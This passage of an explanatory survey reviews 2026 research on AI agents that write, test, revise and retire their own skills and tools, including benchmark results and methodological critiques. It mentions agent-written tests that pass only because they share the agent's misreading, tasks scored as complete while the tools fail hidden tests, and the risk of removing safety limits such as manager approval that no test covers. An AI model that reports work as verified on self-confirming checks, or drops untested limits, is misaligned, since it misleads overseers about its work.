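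SkillAny completes tasks in fewer steps but doesn't reduce the time or tokens used per task. On three of the sites, it made 9.4 model calls per task, compared with 5.3 for an agent without skills, and took about 1.8 times as long. It used at least 23,300 tokens per task instead of 19,700, so it never reaches the break-even point. But it solved more tasks, so it used about 68,000 tokens per solved task, compared with 79,000 without skills.

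## How are self-made skills checked, repaired and retired?

Even a good search can return a skill that is wrong, so systems that keep what their agents write usually run an admission check to decide whether a new skill enters the library. These systems also need a way to correct skills later, and some remove the ones that no longer help.

### How a test can repeat a tool's mistake

Norvik writes prices with a comma before the cents. Suppose it also puts a full stop after the thousands, so a pump that costs 1,250 euros appears as "1.250". The agent has understood the comma but not the full stop. It writes a function to convert prices, and two tests:

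```
def price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", "."))

assert price("12,50") == 12.5
assert price("1.250") == 1.25
```

Both tests pass, and the number of records still matches the total on Norvik's sheet, so the agent loads the pump into the database at 1.25 euros. The second test can't reveal the mistake because the agent based both the function and the expected answer on the same misreading. An old invoice for the pump would reveal it, because someone else wrote the price on it.

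### What each admission check can establish

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest:

| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | It doesn't crash on the inputs tried | Any of its answers |
| Tests that the agent wrote | The code does what the agent had in mind | Anything the agent misunderstood |
| Agreement between samples | The result isn't a one-off slip | Mistakes the model makes nearly every time |
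| A model acting as judge | The skill looks sound to another reader | Plausible errors, especially on problems the judge couldn't solve |
| A retry of the task that led to the skill | The skill helps with that task | It may help with no other |
| Held-out tasks, which the agent didn't see when writing the skill | The skill helps with similar tasks | Cases that the tasks don't include |
| Known answers for the tool itself, also held out | The tool is right on those inputs | Other inputs, and whether an agent will use the tool well |

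The order isn't strict. A careful judge is better than a poorly written test. Checking a skill against a few known answers can miss a fault that fifty held-out tasks would expose.

To check agreement between samples, the software has the model write several versions of a tool and keeps the result that most of them give. This removes an error that only one version in five makes, such as misreading "1.250", but if four versions make the same mistake, the software keeps the wrong result.

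Judges are convenient because they need no tests. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge scored skills from their text alone. In 108 of 126 pairs (85.7%), the skill with the higher score also did better in executable tests. Because the pairs reuse the same skills, they provide less independent evidence than 126 separate comparisons would. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 84% of cases involving skills and accepted 9% of the unsupported ones. For helper tools that the agent had written, it agreed with people on 88% of cases and accepted 6% of the unsupported ones.

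*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) points out that judges in research on self-improving skills typically have access to the correct answer. On SealQA, a question-answering benchmark, the judge gets the question, the reference answer and the agent's response. It only has to compare the response with a known answer, so its accuracy is poor evidence of how well a judge would do without one.

One way to test a skill is to retry a failed task with it. In *SkillMentor* (2026), when one model fails a task, another writes a skill, and the first model tries the task again using that skill. The skill enters the library only if it has a valid format and the measured improvement exceeds 0.5. A successful retry doesn't show whether the skill is a general procedure or just notes that happen to fit one task, so SkillMaster tried each edit on four related tasks during training.

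### Tool-Genesis: tools that run but give wrong answers

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, applied weak and strong checks to the same tools. Their benchmark has 86 sets of tools, with 508 tools in all. For each set, a model gets only a description of what is needed. It has to decide which tools to make, define their inputs and write a working server, a program through which an agent can call them. The researchers then measure the result at four levels:

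1. **Basic compliance.** The server lists its tools in a valid format, starts, and keeps responding.
2. **Interface.** The tools and their inputs match those of a reference set. The score, F1, falls both for missing tools and for superfluous ones.
3. **Function.** The tools pass unit tests, of which there are 9,441. A stricter version includes boundary cases and invalid inputs.
4. **Usefulness.** A fixed agent, running on a small Qwen3 model, attempts tasks with the tools. A judge decides whether it succeeded, and the researchers compare its success with what it achieves using the reference tools.

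Most of the unit tests come from recorded calls to the original tools, so the model being tested didn't write the expected answers. The researchers ran each model both with direct prompting, where it wrote everything in one pass, and as a code agent, where it had up to ten steps to run and fix its code.

| | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, code agent | Gemini 3 Flash, direct | Gemini 3 Flash, code agent |
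|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid list of tools | 82.6% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| Server starts and responds | 75.9% | 94.1% | 14.0% | 97.7% |
| Interface match (F1) | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.912 |
| Unit tests | 28.1% | 42.1% | 8.4% | 44.8% |
| Strict unit tests | 16.1% | 24.6% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Task success | 37.2% | 60.4% | 10.3% | 58.1% |

Letting the models run their code fixed nearly all of the servers that wouldn't start, but it did much less to fix wrong answers, presumably because wrong answers don't produce error messages as crashes do. When both models worked as code agents, their servers almost always ran but scored only about 25% on the strict tests. Checking that the code runs is therefore a very weak test for admitting a skill.

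Task success is higher than the unit test scores, partly because a task may need only the parts of a tool that work. A useful tool can also fail a test if its output differs slightly from the reference. The paper's text gives Gemini's strict score as 72.6%, but its results table gives 25.5%, so individual figures may be unreliable. The models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher.

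### Beyond Task Completion: when a passed task hides a bad tool

Tool-Genesis tests tools soon after a model has written them. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examine what happens to a library as an agent goes on using it. Their benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, consists of sessions of 11 tasks, always with the same roles:

- three warm-up tasks that use supplied tools
- two tasks that need a tool the agent doesn't have
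- two variants for which it could reuse that tool
- one task that requires several tools in combination
- one task that returns to an earlier job, to see whether changes to the library have broken anything
- two tasks with unusual or malformed inputs

The benchmark counts a reuse whenever the agent calls a tool that existed before the current task, and treats the reuse as correct if the task passes and incorrect if it fails. The combination task measures composition, and the return to an earlier job measures regression. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recorded passes and failures only for whole sessions, so they don't report separate results for composition and regression.

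They tested five methods with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 51 tasks that a program could mark. An agent that made no tools completed 33.7% of them. The three methods that made tools completed between 28.7% and 35.8%. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 8 percentage points, so it rules out a large benefit from making tools but not a modest one.

The researchers then repeated the runs, kept the code of all 222 tools, and tested each tool on 10 to 22 inputs the agent had never seen. Of these tools, 215 (96.8%) got no correct answers. Most of the 215 didn't simply crash, and on average the tools handled about half of the awkward inputs without an error. Human-written tools for the same jobs passed every test.

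Agents still completed about a third of their tasks with these libraries, because a task checks only one output for one input. In an earlier trial, an agent using a Sonnet model wrote a decoder for an unfamiliar binary format and tests for it. The session scored 95% on task completion, but the decoder scored 0.50 on the agent's own tests and zero on the hidden ones.

The 96.8% figure probably overstates how often the tools computed the wrong thing. One tool that scored zero in the Sonnet trial calculates HMAC-SHA256, a standard code for authenticating messages, and imports Python's built-in libraries for it, so it would be hard to get wrong on every input. The hidden tests may have required a different output format, or tested a larger job that included this calculation as one step. The human-written tools wouldn't reveal such a mismatch if the people who wrote them knew what format the tests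 required. But the wrong format could also make a later task that calls the tool fail, so the gap still matters.

With the simplest tool-making method, 36 of 54 tool reuses were incorrect. The proportion was the same, 18 of 27, for the agent that made no tools and could reuse only the supplied ones, so many of the failures probably came from difficult tasks rather than bad tools.

### Which evidence should change a skill?

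If an agent fails a task despite having a skill for it, the skill may be wrong, the agent may have ignored it, or a website may have been down. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these cases before changing the skill library. The system splits the record of a run into subtasks, each with one objective. A model then judges whether each subtask succeeded and whether the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment was mainly responsible. Only a success that includes a reusable discovery can lead to an edit, which must be as small as the evidence allows.

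If Norvik switched to four rows per product, the old parser would fail, but SkillsVote could update the skill's instructions only after the agent had worked out the new layout and loaded the prices. The disadvantage is that a faulty skill stays as it is until an agent finds a way around the fault.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, SkillsVote raised the success rates of three models by 2.6, 1.1 and 0.9 points. A simpler method, which turned finished runs into skills without working out what caused the result, changed them by +2.6, −4.1 and −1.0 points. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but SkillsVote also improved all three models on SWE-Bench Pro, by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Its more careful approach seems more reliable at preventing harm than at producing large gains.

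### Rewriting a skill without feedback

Often there are no suitable tasks for testing a revised skill, as might happen when a company wants to shorten a skill or adapt it to a new model. The model can then only reread the skill and improve it by its own judgement. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, using six models and skills written by experts. Each model received a skill and a one-sentence topic, and was told to find problems and improve the text. It then did the same to its own revision, thirty times in all, without seeing a task or a result.

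On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the pass rate fell by an average of 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. After thirty rewrites, all six models scored lower than with the original skills, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. On LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, the rewritten skills gave about the same results as no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, they gave slightly worse results than no skill (78.7% against 81.1%). GPT-5.6-Luna did worse with the rewritten skills in all 16 repeats of SkillsBench, so the decline isn't an accident of single runs.

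Guo and colleagues' explanation is that rewriting pulls a skill towards what the model would have written unaided, which they call the model's prior. To estimate this prior, they had each model write ten versions of each skill from its topic alone. They split the original skills into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and a judge checked which items appeared in the ten versions. After thirty rounds of rewriting, 84.2% of the items found in all ten versions had survived, compared with 23.1% of those found in none.

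Any model would write "check the file format first" in a skill for Norvik's price lists, but it would need to have seen the file to write "skip the header that repeats after a page break". If a rewrite drops the second instruction and keeps the first, the skill still reads well but has lost its most useful line.

To test whether these losses caused the decline, the researchers put the lost items back in separate groups. The table shows average success rates:

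| | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Restoring lost items that the model sometimes writes | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Restoring lost items that it never wrote | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Restoring all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The comparison between the two groups isn't quite fair. On SkillsBench, the rewrites lost almost twice as many items that the model never wrote as items that it sometimes wrote, so restoring the first group puts back more material. A smaller experiment avoids this by deleting equal numbers of words from the original skills. Removing items that the model never wrote lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points on average, while removing the others raised it by 0.6 points. The experiment used only two models and one run per task, but its result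 is in the same direction as the first comparison.

A second model is unlikely to notice what the first one left out. On average, 82% of the items that one model never wrote were also never written by a second model, compared with 48% expected by chance. This overlap is also a reason to be cautious about using agreement between models to decide which skills to admit.

These results apply best to skills that contain knowledge from outside the model, such as an expert's knowledge or what an agent learned by working through a real file. A skill that a model writes from the topic alone has much less of this knowledge to lose. Most systems would run fewer than thirty rounds without feedback, so the loss after one rewrite is the more practical figure. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was an exception, gaining 2.3 points from its first rewrite.

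### SkillDiff: mark the text instead of rewriting it

Guo and colleagues' remedy, SkillDiff, keeps the skill's wording and adds a bold "FOCUS" tag to each item that appears in none of the model's ten versions. It also adds a short note at the top with an instruction for the agent to carry the tagged procedures, parameters and exceptions into its plan as written. Preparing a skill takes 21 model calls, and the tags and note add 129 words on average.

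SkillDiff raised the pass rate of all six models on SkillsBench, by 4.8 points on average. Much of that average comes from GPT-5.6-Luna, which gained 12.6 points. The other five gained between 1.1 and 5.7 points, with an average of 3.2, or about three tasks out of 87. It is encouraging that every model improved, but several of the gains are too small to mean much individually.

Guo and colleagues compared SkillDiff only with the unmarked skill, so it is also unclear how much the tags matter. Testing the note alone, or tags on random items, would show whether agents benefit from knowing which lines are unusual or simply from a reminder to follow instructions closely.

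### How people revise skills in practice

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of 84,200 public skills on the code-hosting site GitHub through 750,898 commits (saved changes). It doesn't separate the skills that agents wrote from the rest.

Only 35.2% of the skills include steps for checking the result, and 49.6% say what to do when something fails. Under the four-part definition, many skills therefore have a procedure but a poor stopping rule. In addition, 28.9% don't state when an agent should use them, which makes them harder to find.

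Most revision happens early. When a skill changes more than once, the next change comes within a week 83.1% of the time. After that, many skills seem to be left alone. Fewer than five revisions have been made to 58.5% of them. These figures overstate how much maintenance a typical skill gets, because Huang and colleagues included only skills with more than three commits. The 4% with more than 20 revisions are mostly packages with scripts or files tied to a particular project, which have to change when the project does.

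For 5,628 of the more active skills, a model labelled what each change did and why. Its labels for the type of change matched human ones about 82% of the time, so the shares are approximate:

- About half of the changes improved a skill that already worked, usually by adding detail.
- About 13% simplified a skill, for instance by removing duplicate instructions.
- Only 4.7% affected the steps for checking results, although most skills have none.

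Attempts to make skills safer had little measurable effect. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners before and after 876 changes meant to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%. The other reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, but there is little reason here to assume that an edit labelled as a security fix has worked.

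### When should a skill leave the library?

People on GitHub add to skills far more often than they trim them, and an agent that saves a skill after every task has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe how performance stops improving when a library grows and nobody removes the skills that don't help. They also built Ratchet, an agent that retires skills based on their results and limits how many can be active at once.

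Disuse is the easiest signal to collect. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, records how often it views, uses and edits each skill. It marks long-unused skills as stale and later archives them, by default only if an agent created them. Archiving unused skills is a sensible way to clear out near-duplicates, but disuse doesn't measure quality. An agent may run a faulty price parser every day and leave a correct skill for the annual accounts unused for eleven months.

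Other systems use the success rate. SkillMentor removes a skill if fewer than 5% of the tasks for which it was retrieved succeed. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) puts new skills on probation and estimates their reliability as

η = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

An untested skill starts with η at 0.5. One success in one trial raises it to 0.67, not 1, and nine successes in ten raise it to 0.83. The skill becomes active after enough trials if η passes a threshold. Repeated failures or a user's rejection can send it to the archive. The formula stops a single lucky result from counting for too much, but it doesn't allow for difficulty. A skill that agents use only on hard tasks may score poorly even if those tasks would go worse without it. Measuring a skill's contribution to the result accounts for difficulty better, but requires a comparison with runs that don't use the skill.

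### How a lenient judge stops retirement

All of these success rates depend on recognising failures. For tasks such as writing a report, another model usually judges whether the attempt failed. Zhang and colleagues found in *The Blind Curator* (2026) that a judge which misses too many failures can prevent any skill from being retired.

A simplified rule shows how. Suppose the software retires any skill with a success rate below 50%. Let *s* be the skill's true success rate, *m* the share of successes that the judge marks as failures, and *f* the share of failures that it passes. The software then sees a success rate of

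s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f

Suppose a bad skill succeeds only 20% of the time. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time in both directions, the software measures a success rate of 0.12 + 0.32 = 44% and retires the skill. If the judge recognises every success but still passes 40% of failures, the software measures 0.20 + 0.32 = 52% and keeps it. The second judge makes fewer mistakes overall but leads to the wrong decision. In this example, the software stops retiring the skill once *f*, the share of failures the judge passes, reaches 37.5%, which raises the measured success rate to the 50% cutoff. More data can't help, because it only makes the estimate of 52% more precise.

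Zhang and colleagues studied retiring skills based on their contribution and found the same pattern. They added errors to a reliable scoring program, first in a report-writing task and then in code generation. Retirement still worked when the program made errors in both directions, passing some failures and failing some successes. When its only errors were passing failures, retirement stopped working above a sharp threshold, and only judges that passed almost no failures avoided this. By that standard, even the 9% of unsupported cases that EvoSpatial's judge accepted for skills could be too many.

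An operator might not notice that the judge's errors are leaving bad skills in the library, because the quality of the agent's work can hold steady. Quality fell only when the errors also reduced the number of new skills, presumably because the agent saw fewer failures to learn from. A limit on the library's size can also hide the problem, since the software keeps removing skills whether or not it can identify the bad ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the judge before deployment by giving it deliberately flawed pieces of work and counting how many it approves.

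Even a perfect judge can't tell whether an instruction matters if no test includes a case where it applies. Suppose the Norvik skill tells the agent to get a manager's approval before loading any price that has risen by more than 20%. If no test includes such a rise, deleting that line will shorten the skill without changing its success rate. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes steps in a task from limits on what the agent may do. Task success can justify removing steps that the model no longer needs spelled out, and a stronger model may need fewer of them. But task success can't justify removing a limit unless the tests include cases where that limit applies.

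## Do skills that agents write for themselves improve results?

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether agents do better with self-made skills than without them, and the results conflict. Self-made skills lowered success rates by about 10 percentage points in one experiment and raised them by about 20 in another. Skills written by people helped much more consistently.

### SkillsBench: the same tasks with and without skills

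*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that many later studies have reused. Its June 2026 version has 87 tasks, such as finding flood-prone stations in river data or filling in a court form. Each agent attempts every task three times without skills and three times with curated ones. A test script checks the output, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement. Because the model, harness and tasks are the same in both conditions, the difference between the two scores should come mostly from the skills.

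Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On the flood task, agents without a skill improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With the curated skill, which specified the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that carry it out, they passed 68.5% of the time.

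The average gain of 16.6 points shows what good skills can do on tasks that need them. Reviewers accepted only 87 of 400 submitted tasks and rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. They also picked skills from the top quarter for quality, so an ordinary skill from a public collection would probably help less.

Even these skills don't help every agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested them with three models in three harnesses. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others, partly because some agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedure.

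### What happened when agents wrote the skills

SkillsBench also has a third condition, in which the agent writes the skills itself. The June version uses two separate sessions:

1. The harness removes the curated skills and gives the agent a single skill, Anthropic's skill-creator, which explains how to write others.
2. The agent reads the task and inspects its files. Its instructions are to write one or more reusable skill packages and not to solve the task.
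3. A new session starts with the same model and harness. It gets the task and the new packages, but none of the reasoning from the first session.
4. The test script checks the result as usual.

Li and colleagues tested self-made skills with Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. These skills lowered the three pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. The average fell from 41.9% to 31.6% with self-made skills but rose to 62.8% with curated ones.

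The researchers found three causes of the decline: some agents never opened the packages, writing the packages took effort away from the task, and some skills contained confident errors, such as a unit mistake that made a quantity wrong by a factor of 1,000. An unread package can't by itself make an agent do worse than it would without one, so the other two causes probably account for most of the decline. Confident errors are especially harmful because an agent that trusts its skill may not check something it would otherwise have worked out correctly.

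The experiment has some flaws, but they are too small to explain a drop of this size. Of the 261 attempts planned for each combination, two combinations were missing three each and the other was missing eight. Codex and Gemini CLI wrote each package once and used it for all three attempts, so one bad package could spoil all three. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a sandbox, so files from the first could remain in the second. The researchers attribute one win for self-made skills to leakage, so their benefit was, if anything, slightly overstated.

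The February version of SkillsBench reported a much smaller decline, averaging 1.3 points over five combinations. Results ranged from a loss of 5.6 points with GPT-5.2 to a gain of 1.4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and most changes were within the margin of error. Unlike in June, the agent wrote down relevant knowledge and then solved the task in the same session, so it could still correct its notes from what it had just seen. The June version also used different models, 87 tasks instead of 84, and three attempts instead of five. The larger decline in June is therefore not evidence that newer models write worse skills.

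### One finance experiment in two papers

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, August 2026) tested agents on investment work, such as building a portfolio within set limits or estimating losses in a market crash. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, October 2026) reported that self-made skills had almost no effect on such work. It appears to be a second study confirming the first.

Both papers report the same experiment. Each describes 17,820 attempts, of which 17,176 gave valid answers, and their scores match on all 12 types of task. They disagree on one setting, the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The first paper gives it as 0 and the second as 0.7. The October paper adds two conditions, a small follow-up experiment and a review of the scoring.

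In the self-made condition, the agent had to write one to three skill documents, load them again and solve the task, all within 12 turns. Scores range from 0 to 1. These are the averages for eight models, leaving out a ninth that scored zero on everything:

| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 |
| Documents it wrote itself | 0.371 |
| Documents written by people | 0.422 |
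| Tools written by people | 0.561 |
| The full curated package, with documents and tools | 0.528 |

The gain of 0.005 from self-made skills could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.011. Meanwhile, the median number of tokens per attempt doubled, from about 20,000 to 40,000.

The usual comparison, 0.371 with self-made skills against 0.528 with the curated package, is unfair to the agents. The package includes tested programs for the calculations, while the agents had only the documents they wrote. Agents scored 0.051 lower with their own documents than with human-written documents alone, about a third of the gap to the full package.

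Even that smaller gap partly reflects scoring rather than expertise. In one type of task, agents had to name a portfolio's main risks, and the scorer accepted only exact labels. The human-written document listed those labels, but an agent writing its own document had little chance of guessing them. This type of task accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.051 gap. When Bek and colleagues corrected the scoring, the benefit of the curated package on these tasks fell from 0.376 to 0.079 among the six models that ran without serious technical failures.

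The 12-turn limit also made self-made skills look worse than they might in ordinary use, since writing and rereading them used up turns. In the follow-up, with four models and no cut-off on document length, self-made skills improved the score by 0.039. Human-written documents were still 0.066 better than self-made ones.

Results also varied between models around the average of 0.005. Of the six that ran properly, GPT-4.1 had the lowest score without skills (0.330) and gained the most from its own (0.068). Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score without skills (0.534) and lost the most (0.046). Some of this could be noise, because a model that scored low by chance without skills would tend to score higher with them. But a model that needs less advice could also plausibly lose more by spending turns writing it.

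### MUSE-Autoskill: skills made from successful attempts

Lin and colleagues got much more favourable results with MUSE-Autoskill. The agent tests each new skill before adding it to its library. If a skill's package includes unit tests, the skill must pass them. Otherwise the agent relies on weaker signals, such as whether the skill runs in a sandbox. Only 8% of the packages in the main experiment included tests, so the agent judged most skills by these weaker signals.

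For the experiment, the agent first attempted each task without skills. When an attempt was usable, the agent turned the record of it into a skill. It then attempted the same task five more times with that skill. The researchers did this with 75 SkillsBench tasks and three agents, all running on GPT-5.5:

| Agent | No skills | Its own skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 46.95% | 53.42% | 59.67% |
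| Codex | 44.80% | 47.52% | 57.58% |
| Claude Code | 42.43% | 44.27% | 56.15% |

All three agents improved with their own skills but improved more with human-written ones. The paper's headline result, that MUSE-Autoskill's skills beat human-written ones by 85.24% to 81.17%, covers only the 47 tasks for which the agent produced a skill. The 53.42% in the table counts the other 28 tasks as failures.

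This is less harsh than it sounds, because the agent also scored zero on those 28 tasks without skills. Its 74.92% average on the other 47 tasks accounts for its whole score on all 75 (74.92% × 47/75 = 46.95%). With human-written skills, by the same arithmetic, it scored about 24% on the 28. MUSE-Autoskill therefore wrote better skills than people did for tasks it could already do at least some of the time, but it had none for the tasks it couldn't do at all, where a skill would have been most useful.

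The comparison on the 47 tasks is also slightly unfair to the people who wrote the curated skills, because SkillsBench's rules barred them from including a task's file names, folder paths or constants. Lin and colleagues inspected all 50 of MUSE-Autoskill's packages for leaked answers and found none that contained the expected output, read the answer files or behaved differently depending on the task's name. But some packages did include fixed file names, paths or numerical ranges from the original attempt, which isn't cheating but does make a task easier to repeat.

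Such details can also make results worse. In one task, the agent had to control the temperature in a simulated building, and its skill included a calibration routine that had worked on the first attempt. The simulation's noise varied from run to run, so the routine sometimes produced unstable settings, and the success rate fell from 80% to 20%. With a skill for a spreadsheet of economic data, however, success rose from 20% to 100%. That skill included the name of a suitable software library, the formulas and an instruction to recompute the results as a check.

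Skills made by MUSE-Autoskill raised Hermes's score by 14.7 points compared with using no skills. Skills made by Claude Code raised it by 8.7 points, while those made by Codex made no difference. But Hermes used the skills on the tasks they came from, so this doesn't test whether they would help with new tasks.

Writing a skill took a median of 364,000 tokens. A run then took 499,000 tokens with the self-made skill, 638,000 with human-written skills, and 579,000 with no skill. By the break-even rule, the self-made skill saves enough tokens to make up for writing it after about three uses, compared with human-written skills. Compared with no skill, it takes about five uses. Both estimates leave out the tokens spent on attempts that produced no skill.

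### SkillLearnBench: new versions of the same task

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, tested whether a skill works beyond the case it came from. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, in a total of 100 versions with different data, numbers or wording. A model writes skills from one version of a task. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts all the versions. The researchers tried four ways of writing skills, each with six models:

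| How the model writes the skill | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% |
| In one pass, without attempting the task | 30.4% |
| By attempting the task with a first draft, then revising it once | 31.1% |
| With advice from a teacher that can see the human-written skills | 27.5% |
| With Anthropic's skill-creator procedure | 27.3% |
| People write it | 74.5% |

Self-made skills roughly tripled the success rate, but agents still did far worse with them than with human-written skills. Zhong and colleagues write that the best method closes about 45% of the gap between using no skill and using human-written skills, but that figure comes from the best of 24 combinations of method and model. On average, the best method closes only about a third of the gap.

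The choice of tasks exaggerates both differences. The researchers included a task only if the agent failed at least half the time without a skill and human-written skills led to at least one success on every version. The tasks therefore left a lot of room for self-made skills to help, and human-written skills had already worked on them.

Success on new versions of a task was about as high as on the version the model had seen. This is good evidence that self-made skills can apply beyond a single case, though the new versions keep the task's basic structure. The benefit depended heavily on the type of work. On office tasks such as filling in forms and writing offer letters, the success rate rose from zero to between 31% and 54%. On a small group of tasks that included sorting messy files, it fell from 16.7% to between 4% and 15%.

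Lin and colleagues found smaller gains on the same benchmark. Their agents, running on GPT-5.5, solved 33% to 43% of the versions without skills. With its own skills, MUSE-Autoskill solved five more versions out of 100, Claude Code four more and Codex one more. The agents attempted each version only once, so differences this small could be luck.

### Why do the results conflict?

The experiments differ in several ways, including when the agent writes its skills:

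| Experiment | When the agent writes the skill | No skill | Self-made | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, February | Before solving the task, in the same session | 22.3% | 21.0% | 38.8% |
| SkillsBench, June | Before solving the task, in a separate session | 41.9% | 31.6% | 62.8% |
| FinSkillBench | Before solving the task, in the same session | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.528 |
| MUSE-Autoskill | After a usable attempt | 46.95% | 53.42% | 59.67% |
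| SkillLearnBench | Before or after an attempt, depending on the method | 10.2% | 27% to 31% | 74.5% |

(The SkillsBench rows include only the combinations that wrote their own skills.)

Differences in procedure must explain a good deal of the conflict between these results. Differences in tasks can't explain much of it, because three of the four benchmarks and experiments draw mainly on SkillsBench tasks. The choice of model can't explain all of it either, because GPT-5.5 in Codex lost at least 8.1 points with its own skills in SkillsBench but gained 2.7 in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

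An agent that writes a skill before trying the task doesn't know what will go wrong, so the skill will lack details such as Norvik's repeated header. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* supports this explanation.

In that 2026 paper, agents explored a task and then revised existing skills to suit it, which raised Claude's pass rate on SkillsBench from 40.1% to 48.2%. Agents that revised skills without access to the task could tidy the text but couldn't identify which parts mattered. The method lowered a Kimi model's pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%, apparently because the model misjudged which skills were useful.

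However, attempting a task helps an agent write a better skill only if the agent learns something true from the attempt. In SkillLearnBench, a model that attempted the task and revised its skill scored only 0.7 points higher than one that wrote the skill in a single pass.

MUSE-Autoskill produced a skill for every task on which it scored above zero without skills. This suggests that the benchmark's own scores, or something close to them, determined which attempts were usable. Agents doing real work rarely get such reliable feedback.

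Zhong and colleagues tested feedback more directly by extending the revisions to four rounds. When the model reviewed only its own work, success rose after the first revision and then fell sharply, much as skills got worse when rewritten without feedback. When a teacher gave advice, success kept rising through the fourth round. But this test used one model and three office tasks, and the teacher could see the human-written skills. In the full benchmark, with fewer rounds, the teacher's advice led to slightly worse results than self-review.

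Choosing only the tasks with a successful attempt explains why MUSE-Autoskill's skills appear to beat human ones. It doesn't explain why they beat having no skill, because that comparison uses the same tasks with and without the skills. Selection may even work against the skills in that comparison, because some of the first successes were probably lucky and new attempts at those tasks would tend to do slightly worse.

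Testing a skill on the task it came from probably accounts for a good part of MUSE-Autoskill's gain. A skill made from a successful attempt can record the file format, software library and output layout that worked, so the retest partly measures how reliably an agent can repeat a success. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. But SkillsBench also tests each skill on the task it came from, and its agents did worse, so the advantage seems to depend on having a success to record. SkillLearnBench's results on new versions of tasks suggest that self-made skills can do more than help an agent repeat a past success.

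The effect of generated skills also depends on how much help the agent needs. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain from them across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, and a control text of the same length did about as well. Where agents already did well, the skills repeated what they knew. Where they did moderately well, the skills gave conflicting advice, and where they did badly, they lacked statistical reasoning that the skills didn't supply.

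*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more favourable results. When a model answered in a single call, without tools or retries, generated skills often did better than handcrafted ones. Weaker models benefited more consistently. On one group of tasks, the better of the two kinds of skill added 14.2 points for the small model Gemma 4 E4B but only 3.1 for GPT-5.4.

Getting agents to open their skills more often probably wouldn't be enough to fix the poor results. Agents in the finance experiment loaded their own skills in 97.7% of attempts and gained almost nothing. In SkillLearnBench, agents used the skills from Anthropic's procedure most often, 84% of the time, yet those skills had the lowest average success rate.

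Adding code might help more, at least for calculations. Nearly all the self-made skills in SkillLearnBench contained only text, while about a third of the human-written ones included scripts. In the finance experiment, human-written tools helped far more than human-written documents. But skills with code aren't always better. About 90% of MUSE-Autoskill's packages were a single instruction file, yet its packages helped more than those of Codex and Claude Code, which included scripts much more often.

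## When results improve, is reuse the cause?

An agent that makes its own tools usually also makes more attempts at each problem, corrects more of its errors and uses more computation. Any of these could raise its score, even if it never reuses a stored tool. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that reusing tools helped.

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) looked for reuse in TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems reported to improve results in mathematics. They found almost none in either.

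### TroVE: fifteen programs and a vote

Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024), in *TROVE*, had a small model, CodeLlama-7B, work through a stream of problems, starting with an empty library:

1. For each problem, the model writes 15 programs. Five use functions from the library, five create a new function, and five use only ordinary Python.
2. The software runs all 15, drops any that crash and picks the most common answer. If there is a tie, the program with the fewest operations wins.
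3. If the winning program contains a new function, the function enters the library.
4. Every 200 problems, the software deletes functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) uses, where n is the number of problems so far. After 200 problems the cut-off is 1.15, so a function needs two uses to stay.

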